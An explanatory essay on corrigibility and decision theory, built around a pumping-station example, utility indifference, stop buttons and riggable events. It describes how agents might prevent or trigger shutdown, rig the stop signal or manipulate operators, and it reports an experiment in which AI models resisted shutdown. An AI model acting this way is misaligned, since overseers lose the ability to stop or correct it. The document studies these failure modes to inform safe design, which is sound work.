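# Can an agent coherently plan as if a possible event will never happen?

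## The question and a worked example

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. In the standard picture, a rational agent has probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly it expects each possible event, and utilities, which measure how much each outcome is worth to it. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. A designer can deliberately depart from this picture by building an agent that chooses as though some event E will never happen, although E can happen and the agent may know that it can. In this report, the *as-if assumption* is the feature that makes the agent choose this way.

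The idea comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where E is typically someone pressing a machine's stop button. Researchers hope that a machine that plans as though nobody will ever press the button will have no reason to guard it. It is much less clear whether an agent can plan this way coherently, and whether it would keep doing so once it understood its own design.

### The pumping station

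Suppose an agent runs a pumping station. During the coming shift, a stop signal (E) will arrive with probability 0.1, which the agent cannot change. If the signal arrives, a stop valve has to close. Before the shift, the agent can either service the valve, which takes a little time away from pumping, or skip the service. If the agent has serviced the valve, a stop does no damage and the shift is worth nothing. If it hasn't, the valve jams when the signal arrives and the station floods.

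| | No signal (0.9) | Signal, E (0.1) | True expected value | Value to the as-if planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Skip | 101 | −1,000 | −9.1 | 101 |

To fill in the fourth column, we take each state of the world that does not depend on the agent, multiply its probability by the act's value in that state, and add the results. This is the usual rule, which Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* traces to the statistician Leonard Savage. Servicing comes to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Skipping comes to 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = 90.9 − 100 = −9.1. An ordinary planner therefore services the valve. The as-if planner drops the column for E, compares 100 with 101, and skips, which gains one unit if E does not happen but lowers true expected value by 99.1.

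Skipping is sometimes the right choice. Let p be the probability of the signal. Servicing is then worth 100(1 − p) and skipping is worth 101(1 − p) − 1,000p, so skipping is better by 1 − 1,001p, which is positive exactly when p is below 1/1001. An ordinary planner who expected a stop less often than about once in a thousand shifts would also be right to skip. The as-if planner acts like someone with that belief, but it would still skip if the true probability were 0.5.

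So the bad choice does not by itself show that the agent is incoherent, because some ordinary agent with different beliefs would make the same choice. If the design is incoherent, the evidence must come from something other than this choice.

### Conditional probability and the zero denominator

Dropping the column for E amounts to computing expected utility conditional on E not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* has the standard formula for the probability of A given B:

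P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

When B is "no signal", the denominator is 0.9, so the conditional probabilities are defined. The probability of no signal given no signal is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the first column gets all the weight and the conditional expected values are 100 and 101.

If the agent adopts the result as its actual opinion, so that P(E) = 0, the ratio formula no longer defines its probabilities conditional on E. For an agent that has skipped the service, the original probability of a flood given the signal is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Under the new probabilities it is 0/0, which is undefined. Rewriting the formula as a product doesn't determine a value either. Easwaran notes that theories of such cases start from the axiom P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B), but when P(B) and P(A and B) are both zero, any value of P(A | B) satisfies it. The agent could be certain of a flood given the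 signal, or certain of no flood, without violating the axiom.

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) calls this the zero denominator problem. The formula leaves even the probability of E given E undefined, although Hájek thinks that if anything about conditional probability is certain, it is that this probability is 1. The problem matters in practice at the pumping station, because the signal arrives in one shift out of ten and the agent then needs an opinion about what is going on.

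An event with probability zero, called a *null event*, need not be impossible. Hájek's examples include an infinitely fine dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1, with no region favoured over any other of the same length. Each point has probability zero, but the dart still hits one of them. Similarly, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. That sequence has probability zero, but so does every other infinite sequence, and one of them will occur. So we can't dismiss the question of what would follow from an event just because the event has probability zero.

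Assigning the probabilities differently can't avoid this. At most two mutually exclusive events can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Each of these groups is finite, so only countably many of the events (no more than there are whole numbers) can have positive probability. If the possibilities are as numerous as the points on a line, nearly all of them must lack an ordinary positive probability. Yet questions conditional on them often seem to have clear answers. Given that the dart hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it hit 1/4 is surely one half. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, with unconditional probability defined from it.

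Easwaran accepts examples of this sort but rejects another that Hájek relies on. Suppose an agent has learned for certain that a die landed odd. Hájek insists that the probability of "even" given "even" is still 1. Easwaran answers that there is no use in asking for this probability, because nobody updates on, or plans around, a condition that the evidence has fully ruled out.

The stop signal fits neither case neatly. The agent gives it probability zero because a designer set that value, not because the signal is one of infinitely many possibilities or because evidence has excluded it. The agent may itself regard the signal as ruled out, which is perhaps a reason to apply Easwaran's dismissal. But the dismissal depends on the condition never coming up, and the signal's real probability is one in ten.

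### What "as if" can mean

One way to build the as-if planner is to give it the *belief* that the signal has probability zero. The comparison of 100 with 101 follows, but this version leads to the zero denominator.

The designer can also leave the agent's beliefs alone and change its values. The agent still expects the signal with probability 0.1, but every outcome in which the signal arrives now counts for the same fixed amount c, whether or not there is a flood. It therefore knows that a flood may be coming but has no preference about it. Servicing is worth 90 + 0.1c and skipping is worth 90.9 + 0.1c, so skipping is better by 0.9 for any value of c.

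*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term *effective disbelief* for behaving as if an event could never happen. For example, an agent convinced that a coin always lands tails will bet against heads at any odds. An agent that is unsure about the coin will do the same if its reward is fixed at a constant whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet then doesn't affect its reward. The paper's result covers *unriggable* events, whose probability the agent's choice of policy cannot change. The stop signal is assumed to be unriggable.

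The two agents make the same bets but have different beliefs. In a comment on Armstrong's online post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader proposed changing the AI's prior probabilities instead of its utilities. Someone replied, agreeing that this had the same effect, but "at the cost of making the AI believe impossible things". If the event happened, such an agent would know that something it believed impossible had occurred.

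The agent could also *plan in a different model of the world*. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that works out the best action in a deliberately inaccurate "planning world" and then performs that action in the real one. In the planning world, people may still press the stop button, but pressing it does not stop the agent. At the pumping station, the signal would still arrive in one planned shift out of ten, but pumping would continue and the valve would never have to close. The agent would again compare 100 with 101, and skip.

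All these designs neglect the valve, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. A side bet on whether the signal will arrive should distinguish them. The agent with altered beliefs and the agent with altered values will both bet any amount that it won't. Holtman's planner, if it models the bet as paying out normally, should expect to lose that bet one time in ten, because in its planning world the signal still arrives and only its effect is missing.

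### Why anyone would want such an agent

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference*, a short report from Oxford (Armstrong, 2010). The report describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on people. The obvious weakness is that a capable AI would seize the detonator first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong, and the AI would most likely skip it.

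Armstrong's method, *utility indifference*, corrects the AI's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not a chosen event occurs. The designers then connect that event to the explosives. The method appeals mainly because they never have to work out what the AI wants. Armstrong also had to deal with the zero denominator, because the correction uses the expected value of the worlds where the detonation does not occur. If the AI became certain of the detonation beforehand, the calculation would divide zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement as the trigger, so that its probability stays fixed.

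Even within the scenario, it is doubtful that this would have made people much safer. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that people have other ways to stop an AI, so one that ignored the explosives would still have reason to look cooperative until it could survive the rest. The reply conceded that the explosives might make little difference, except perhaps to give people some time while the AI dealt with the other countermeasures.

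Later work moved from explosives to stop buttons, and the goal became a machine that neither resists being stopped nor seeks it. The pumping station shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an ordinary planner could cut the signal wire. With the wire cut, it would skip the service and collect 101 for certain, compared with at most 90 with the wire intact, so it would give up as much as 11 to cut the wire. The designers might respond by making a safe stop worth 200 to the agent, but then it would rather be stopped than work, and would look for ways to set off the signal. The as-if planner gets 101 by its own calculation with the wire intact, so it has no reason to give up anything to cut it.

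Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove the general version. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the agent may not refuse requests, its best plan is to detour to a button that disables them. If accepting requests earns a reward, it loops back to trigger more. Soares and colleagues balance the two cases with a version of Armstrong's correction. They show that the resulting agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press the button, until it observes the button. This as-if behavior was more a consequence of making the agent indifferent than the reason for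 doing so.

People may disagree about how much such a design is needed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and that nothing harmful depended on the task. These seem fair reasons not to read much into one experiment with models from 2025. They affect how urgent the design is, but not whether it is coherent.

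### What the design has to survive

Betting is one test of coherence. An agent that gives the signal probability zero will stake the whole station against a penny that no signal comes, and someone may be able to sell it a set of bets that can lose and cannot win. Other players add a further difficulty, because an operator or a rival who learns that the agent disregards the signal can choose a strategy that exploits this.

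Suppose the agent sees the operators walking toward the stop switch. An ordinary planner would raise its probability for E. But if an agent starts with a probability of zero, the ratio formula implies that it stays at zero after any observation that has positive probability.

The last test is reflection and self-modification. An agent that knows the signal comes in one shift out of ten can calculate that its way of planning yields −9.1, while another would yield 90. If it can rewrite its own code or build a successor to run the station, it has to decide whether the new version or successor should plan the same way.

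## Putting the assumption into beliefs or into values

A designer can put the as-if assumption into the agent's beliefs, by having it assign E probability zero, or into its values, by giving it a constant utility c whenever E happens. At the pumping station, the agent skips the service either way. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove (Theorem 13) that both methods make the same policies best whenever the agent can't affect the probability of E.

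### Why the two routes give the same choices

The proof uses complete histories, which are full sequences of what the agent observes and does. A policy is a rule that picks the next action after any partial history. Each complete history has a reward, and the policy and the world together determine its probability.

Let p be the true probability of E. Take some policy π, go through the histories in which E does not happen, multiply each one's reward by its true probability, and call the total G(π). (A history that leaves it unclear whether E happened counts in proportion to the probability that it didn't.) The agent with deleted beliefs considers only these histories, and it has divided their probabilities by 1 − p to make them add up to 1. It therefore values the policy at

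B(π) = G(π) / (1 − p).

The agent with altered values uses the true probabilities. It gets c whenever E happens and the ordinary reward otherwise, so its value is

V(π) = cp + G(π) = cp + (1 − p) × B(π).

To get from B to V, we multiply by 1 − p and add cp. Neither number depends on the policy, because E is unriggable. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which can't change which of two days was warmer. So whichever policy has the highest B also has the highest V.

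At the pumping station, G is 90 for servicing and 90.9 for skipping, so, as before, skipping is better by 1 with deleted beliefs and by 0.9 with a constant payoff. Even if the designer sets c at minus one million, the values are −99,910 for servicing and −99,909.1 for skipping, and the agent still skips. It can't prevent the signal, and if the signal comes, it loses the same million however well it has prepared.

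The proof requires 1 − p to be the same for every policy. If the agent could set off the signal itself, a c of 1,000 would give it a good reason to. The proof also requires 1 − p to be above zero. Once the signal has arrived, p is 1, B is undefined (0/0), and V is c for every policy. So the equivalence holds only until the agent becomes certain of the signal.

Even before then, the routes may differ in practice, because the theorem is about perfect maximisers. Suppose the agent learns that the signal is 99.9% likely. Skipping is still better by 1 with deleted beliefs, but by only 0.001 with a constant payoff, and an agent that maximises only roughly could easily miss a difference that small. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. They warn that if its estimates differ, the designer has to apply the method to those estimates.

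### What choices cannot reveal

Economists encountered the same equivalence when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) discusses a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. But if she dies, no amount of money will matter to him, so he'll stake anything on her survival. An observer who applies Savage's method to these bets will conclude that he gives her death a probability of zero. Mr. Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them.

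Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent gives it zero probability, and "conatively null" if the agent thinks the event may happen but doesn't care what it gets in that case. Deleting E from the agent's beliefs makes the signal cognitively null, and giving the agent a constant utility if E happens makes the signal conatively null.

The ambiguity also arises for events that the agent considers possible and cares about. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that changing a state's probability and rescaling its utilities to compensate leaves every choice the same. An ordinary planner at the pumping station assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being no signal and 0.1 to there being one. If we change both probabilities to 0.5, multiply the utilities without a signal by 1.8, and multiply those with a signal by 0.2, the expected utility of servicing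 is still 90 and that of skipping is still −9.1.

This makes it hard for operators to tell which kind of as-if planner they have. They might pay it for accurate forecasts of the signal. But the agent with altered values gains from the payment only in futures without a signal, so it does best by forecasting zero, although it believes the probability is 0.1. Baccelli concludes in the earlier paper that identifying beliefs requires evidence beyond choices. The later paper discusses a different view, held by the economists Drèze and Rustichini, that choices can separate beliefs from values only where the agent can influence the event. Baccelli disputes this, but his argument sets null events aside. For null events, the view fits Theorem 13 rather well, since the theorem depends on the agent having no such influence.

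### The wristband robot

The as-if assumption makes the agent careless at the pumping station, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example shows that it can also make an agent more careful. A robot works at the entrance of a concert venue and later at the bar. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and judging by their looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot can give a person a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID, which lowers its reward by 1. A human then checks one person in a hundred, corrects any wristband mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

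The designers would like the robot to give wristbands only to people who look old enough. The robot then earns 149/300 per person, because half the people get a wristband and then a drink, and the expected fine is 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. But giving everybody a wristband earns 99/100 per person, because the robot can serve nearly everyone and the expected fine rises only to 1/200. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore give everybody a wristband so that it can serve more people.

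Let E be the event that no human checks the person, which has probability 0.99. The designers make the robot act as though E never happens by setting its reward to zero whenever E occurs, so c = 0. In the remaining cases, a human corrects every wrong wristband, so the robot's choice at the door affects only how much reward it loses, not who gets a drink. For someone who looks old enough, the robot loses on average 1/3 by giving a wristband, 2/3 by refusing one, and 1 by checking the ID, so it gives the wristband. For someone who looks too young, the first two losses are swapped, so it refuses. Averaged over everyone who gets checked, this policy earns 1/6 per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.

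The designers only had to find an event without which cheating would be useless, and a random inspection is a convenient one. They didn't have to forbid anything or work out how the robot might cheat.

The robot also never finds out that E has happened. If it gives a wristband to someone who looks old enough and receives no fine, the probability that a human checked falls from 1/100 to 2/299, but not to zero. So 1 − p stays positive and the robot always has something to maximise. By contrast, the pumping station's agent will notice the signal when it comes, and someone may need the agent to respond.

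### A utility function that still rewards stopping

Soares and colleagues also leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, but replace the constant with something that still distinguishes a good shutdown from a bad one. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

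For a first act a, let N(a) be the expected value of U_N if nobody presses the button, and let S(a) be the expected value of U_S if somebody does. The agent receives U_N when there is no press, and U_S + f(a) when there is one, where

f(a) = N(a) − S(a).

The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved without the press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press.

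At the pumping station, N is 100 for servicing and 101 for skipping, and S is 0 for servicing and −1,000 for skipping. So f(service) = 100 − 0 = 100, and f(skip) = 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101.

The designer can apply this definition without circularity, even though S(a) depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility function, which contains f. The term f depends only on the first act, so after a press it adds the same amount to every option the agent still has, and the best option is the one with the highest U_S. The designer can therefore work out the agent's response to a press first, and then S(a) and f(a). This also proves Theorem 3, that an agent that observes a press acts like one that maximises U_S.

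Theorem 4 concerns the first act. Let p now be the probability of a press after act a. The expected value of the act is

(1 − p) × N(a) + p × (S(a) + N(a) − S(a)) = N(a).

The two S(a) terms cancel and p drops out, so the agent picks the act with the highest N(a). An ordinary maximiser of U_N that was sure nobody would press the button would make the same choice, and the two agents keep choosing the same way if nobody does press it, because the corrected utility is then U_N (Theorem 5).

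Unlike the constant payoff, the cancellation works even if the agent can change p. It doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because N(a) averages over the futures without a press, and the agent may be able to choose which futures those are. For example, it could use a mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands badly.

The correction for skipping is 1,001 higher than the correction for servicing. Of this, 1 is for the extra pumping and 1,000 for the flood, so the agent receives full compensation for damage it could have prevented. The online post *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, an attendant adjusts the blue box to match the red one. The player should put all $100 in the red box, since every dollar in the blue box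 is wasted. Servicing the valve is like putting money in the blue box. For the same reason, the agent won't give up anything to make sure its successors obey the button.

A fixed reward for stopping would be simpler than f. Soares and colleagues show that, in the simplest version of their model, a reward equal to the most the agent could get without a press is enough. But that amount changes as the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than the fixed reward and the agent has a reason to prevent a press, while after a heavy loss it has a reason to cause one. With more than two steps, f therefore needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, and somebody has to keep them all accurate.

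It may be possible to keep the indifference without ignoring the valve. A wiki article on Armstrong's method describes an agent that gives the two cases fixed weights, such as 0.75 for normal operation and 0.25 for shutdown, whatever their real probabilities. Servicing is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75, and skipping is worth 0.75 × 101 + 0.25 × (−1,000) = −174.25. This agent services the valve, and it gains nothing from merely making the signal more or less likely. However, the designers have to choose the weights and decide how bad a flood is compared with lost pumping, and indifference appealed to people largely because it spared them such judgments.

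*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops the related idea of an agent that maximises expected utility but ignores how likely its run is to be long or short. Thorstad objects that agents trained along these lines give up large gains that a longer run would bring.

### After the signal arrives

Suppose the agent has serviced the valve and the signal comes. It can close the valve and stop, which has utility 0 under U_S, or ignore the signal and keep pumping, which has utility, say, −2,000.

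| | Before: service | Before: skip | After: stop | After: ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted beliefs | 100 | 101 | undefined | undefined |
| Constant payoff | 90 + 0.1c | 90.9 + 0.1c | c | c |
| Corrected utility | 100 | 101 | 100 | −1,900 |

If an agent assigns the event probability zero and the event happens anyway, the agent has no expected values to compare, because each one is 0/0. Its behavior then depends on how its program handles that division, unless the designer adds a rule for what to believe after an event of probability zero.

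With a constant payoff, the values exist but are all the same, so the agent has no reason to resist a person who cuts the power and no reason to close the valve either. That may be acceptable if stopping requires nothing from the agent, as with the explosives in Armstrong's original scenario, but not at a station where the agent has to close the valve itself. The payoff is c for the whole history, so if the operators restart the pumps the next morning, the agent will still have no reason to run them properly until somebody resets its reward.

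The corrected utility makes the agent stop, by the full margin of 2,000 between stopping and ignoring the signal under U_S. Armstrong's version from 2010 would not reliably do this. It applies the same kind of correction to a single utility function, so an agent that survived the event would go on pursuing its old goals. Soares and colleagues' agent changes goals at the right moment, but with only the preparation it has already made. Since it prefers to skip the service, its valve will normally jam when the signal comes. The agent will try to close the valve, because trying is worth −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 and ignoring the signal is worth −2,000 + 1,101 = −899, but the station will flood anyway.

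All of this assumes that someone can write U_S, an assumption Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. Closing a valve is easy to specify, but they also give the harder case of an agent that has started constructing a building when the button is pressed. If the agent halts all its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down what it has built, parts of the agent will have to keep running for hours or days.

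## When the agent can influence the event

Theorem 13 requires the probability of E to be the same whatever the agent does. Stop signals rarely meet that condition, because people send them, and an agent may be able to persuade or alarm those people, or block the signal. When an agent has this kind of influence, deleted beliefs and a constant payoff no longer lead it to the same choices, and either design can give it a reason to interfere with the signal.

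### Riggable and unriggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event by an *indicator*, a function that assigns each complete history a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the event happened in that history. For a partial history h and a policy π, let P(E | h, π) be the average of the indicator over all the ways the history may continue if the agent follows π. The event is unriggable if

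P(E | h, π) = P(E | h, π′)

for every partial history h and every pair of policies π and π′. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Because the condition covers every partial history, an event is riggable even if the agent has no influence over it now but could gain some halfway through the shift.

If E is riggable, the p in the proof becomes p(π), and the two values are

B(π) = G(π) / (1 − p(π))

V(π) = c × p(π) + (1 − p(π)) × B(π).

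For any one policy, we can still convert B to V by multiplying by one number and adding another. But those numbers now differ between policies, so the policy with the highest B may no longer have the highest V.

Thorstad discusses a case of Thornley's in which an agent can leave its stop button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. Suppose that at the pumping station, with the service skipped, the probability of a signal under these options is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.9. As with the reward for a safe stop, the agent with a constant payoff prevents the signal if c is too low and sends it if c is too high. At c = 0 it values trying to prevent a press most, at 99.99, compared with 90.9 for leaving the button alone and 10.1 for pressing it. At c = 200 it values pressing the button most, at 190.1, compared with 110.9 for leaving it alone and 101.99 for trying to prevent a press. Thornley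 proves a general version from six assumptions about the agent's preferences. Thorstad says some natural responses involve denying one of these, that the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button as such.

An agent may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig an event that determines its reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will ask the mother even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows, because that still leaves 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

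They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. One agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, for a reward of 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the same reward function. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. The agent valued this at 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

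The agent with deleted beliefs looks safer, since it values all three of Thornley's options at 101. It still has an interest in when the signal comes, though not in how often.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the stop button on tails. Nobody else will press the button. Their agent, whose corrected utility compensates it for a shutdown, picks the act with the highest expected value given that there is no press. If it watches, that value is

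0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the only future without a press is the one where the coin lands heads. The probability of heads given no press is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the value is

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

So the agent builds the arm, and would give up anything less than 5 to do so. The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the agent shuts down, and its corrected utility gives it the 10 it expected from a future without a press.

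| | Watch | Arm presses on tails | Arm presses on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deleted beliefs or corrected utility | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant payoff | 5 | 5 + 0.5c | 0.5c |

If c is −2, the constant-payoff agent values the first arm at 4 and doesn't build it, while the agent with deleted beliefs builds it. The constant-payoff agent prefers a press to any outcome worth less than c.

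The last column shows the reverse case, in which an arm that presses the button on heads already exists. The agent with deleted beliefs will remove it. Soares and colleagues point out that people can fill the arm's role. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency. And an agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody presses the button for it.

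*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference benefits the user under certain conditions. The main condition is that any policy that does best when there is no shutdown also keeps the human vigilant. This seems a strong assumption, given what the coin example shows about such policies.

The good outcome can be as unlikely as we like. A commenter under *AI indifference through utility manipulation* imagined a lottery that costs the player 1 with probability 0.99 and pays 99 with probability 0.01, for an expected value of zero. Suppose the agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses its stop button unless the ticket wins. The agent considers only futures without a press, and the ticket wins in all of them, so it values the plan at 99 and acts as if it could make the win happen.

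The agent with fixed weights of 0.75 for normal operation and 0.25 for shutdown, which did service the valve, has a similar problem. In an example from the wiki article on Armstrong's method, an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.99. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in the normal-operation case, which has weight 0.75, so the agent acts as if its commitment had cut the risk from 0.99 to 0.25.

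### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to a well-known complaint about *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs it. *Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it brings about. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the contrast as one between giving yourself good news about the world and improving it. In *Causal decision theory* (1988), Lewis criticises the evidential theory for "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent can't control.

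*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) gives an example in which this is expensive. An evidential agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's choices finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then emails the agent to ask for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The email explains all this.

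Once the agent has received the email, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and it loses $150 million. So the agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. With a perfect predictor, an agent that always refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average, while one that always pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A commenter added that an agent that knew of the scheme in advance would have the researcher's emails sent to its spam folder.

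Newcomb's problem is the usual example given to show that evidential decision theory mismanages the news. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the smaller prize. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that this example isn't enough to support the charge, partly because the right answer is still controversial.

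The as-if planner's mistake doesn't depend on that dispute, since an evidential theorist can object to the arm too. An ordinary evidential agent that wanted heads would not build the arm, because building it is no evidence about how the coin will land. The as-if planner also assumes that there will be no press, and once the arm exists, the absence of a press is evidence of heads. Judging acts by their causal effects is not enough to fix the mistake, because the arm does cause a press on tails. The agent has to stop treating "no press" as evidence about the coin, for example by setting it through an intervention, do(no press), instead of conditioning on it.

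### A random event on the wire

One way to remove the agent's influence is to replace the event it can rig with a hypothetical one. Armstrong and colleagues compare two instructions about a reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been there had nobody switched it on. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this kind of method doesn't let people control the agent through the actual event, which is the purpose of a stop button.

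Armstrong's original method, described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), keeps the real button. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event on the wire either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers make the agent indifferent to the random event, not to the button. They also make blocking extremely unlikely, so the button works in practice.

In the notation of the corrected utility, let p be the probability of a press after act a, and let ε be the small probability that the random event blocks the signal. The agent should switch to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. There are three cases:

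- With probability 1 − p, nobody presses. Call the expected value of U_N in this case N₀(a).
- With probability pε, somebody presses but the signal doesn't get through. Call the expected value of U_N in this case N₁(a).
- With probability p(1 − ε), somebody presses and the signal gets through. The agent receives U_S plus the correction N₁(a) − S(a), where S(a) is the expected value of U_S in this case.

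The value of the act is therefore

(1 − p) × N₀(a) + pε × N₁(a) + p(1 − ε) × (S(a) + N₁(a) − S(a)) = (1 − p) × N₀(a) + p × N₁(a).

The agent uses the true probability of a press, but acts as though the signal never gets through. The probability of "pressed and through" drops to zero, and that of "pressed but blocked" stretches from pε to p to fill the gap. Here is the result for the coin and the arm, with ε = 0.001:

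| | True probability | Given no press | With the random event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails, press, signal blocked | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, press, signal through | 0.4995 | 0 | 0 |

The arm is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't give up anything to build it. The lottery plan is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, the same as not playing. Armstrong gave the commenter essentially this answer, saying that the ticket has already lost by the time the random event happens, however the event turns out. The commenter agreed.

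Even with the repair, the agent still neglects the valve. Armstrong adds that the agent has no reason to protect the button either, and may take the button apart if it needs the materials. The agent will also accept very bad bets on the random event.

Preventing the lottery plan now requires the random event to be independent of whatever the agent can do or cares about. If the agent can tamper with the event, the plan works again. The agent makes sure somebody presses the button, so p is 1, and arranges for the wire to block the signal only if the ticket wins. The value of the plan is then N₁, which is 99. This is another reason to use a quantum measurement, as Armstrong recommends, since the agent presumably can't shift its odds.

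The correction must also be calculated separately for each possible past. Armstrong's first idea was to use one average correction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In the good one, a blocked signal is worth 2 to the agent, and in the bad one it is worth 0. A signal that gets through is worth 0 in both. The average correction adds 1 to the value of a signal getting through, so both outcomes have the same expected value. But if the agent learns that it is in the good situation, it will prefer a blocked signal, worth 2, to one that gets through, worth 1. Armstrong solved this by grouping histories that the agent can't tell apart before the random event and giving each group its own correction, here 2 for the good situation and 0 for the bad one.

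### Changing the future but not the past

A false assumption about the future can also distort the agent's beliefs about the past, even if the agent has no influence over the event. Suppose a pipe at the pumping station is cracked in one shift out of ten. The operators send a stop signal in 90% of shifts with a cracked pipe and in one out of ninety shifts with a sound one. The probability of a signal is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, as before. Given no signal, the probability of a crack is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. An agent that plans on there being no signal will act as though the pipe is one-ninth as likely to be cracked as it is, and may decide not to inspect it.

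The designers want the agent to be wrong only about what happens after the event. Let F be the false assumption. For any fact B about the time before the event, P(B | F) should be close to P(B). For a later fact A, P(A | F) may differ greatly from P(A), since the assumption is meant to change the agent's plans for the future.

A random event can achieve this. If the agent assumes that the wire will block any signal, instead of assuming that nobody will send one, the probability of a crack is 0.9 × 0.01/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.1, which is correct. Armstrong suggests the same arrangement for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions and should not use its answers to manipulate people. A random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer, and the oracle acts as though the process will erase it. The oracle then has no reason to shape an answer for its effect on readers, and it doesn't have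 to assume that its questioners have vanished. However, if the agent can find a pattern in the supposed randomness, "the wire will block the signal" becomes evidence about whatever produced the pattern, and the distortion returns.

### Checking a design

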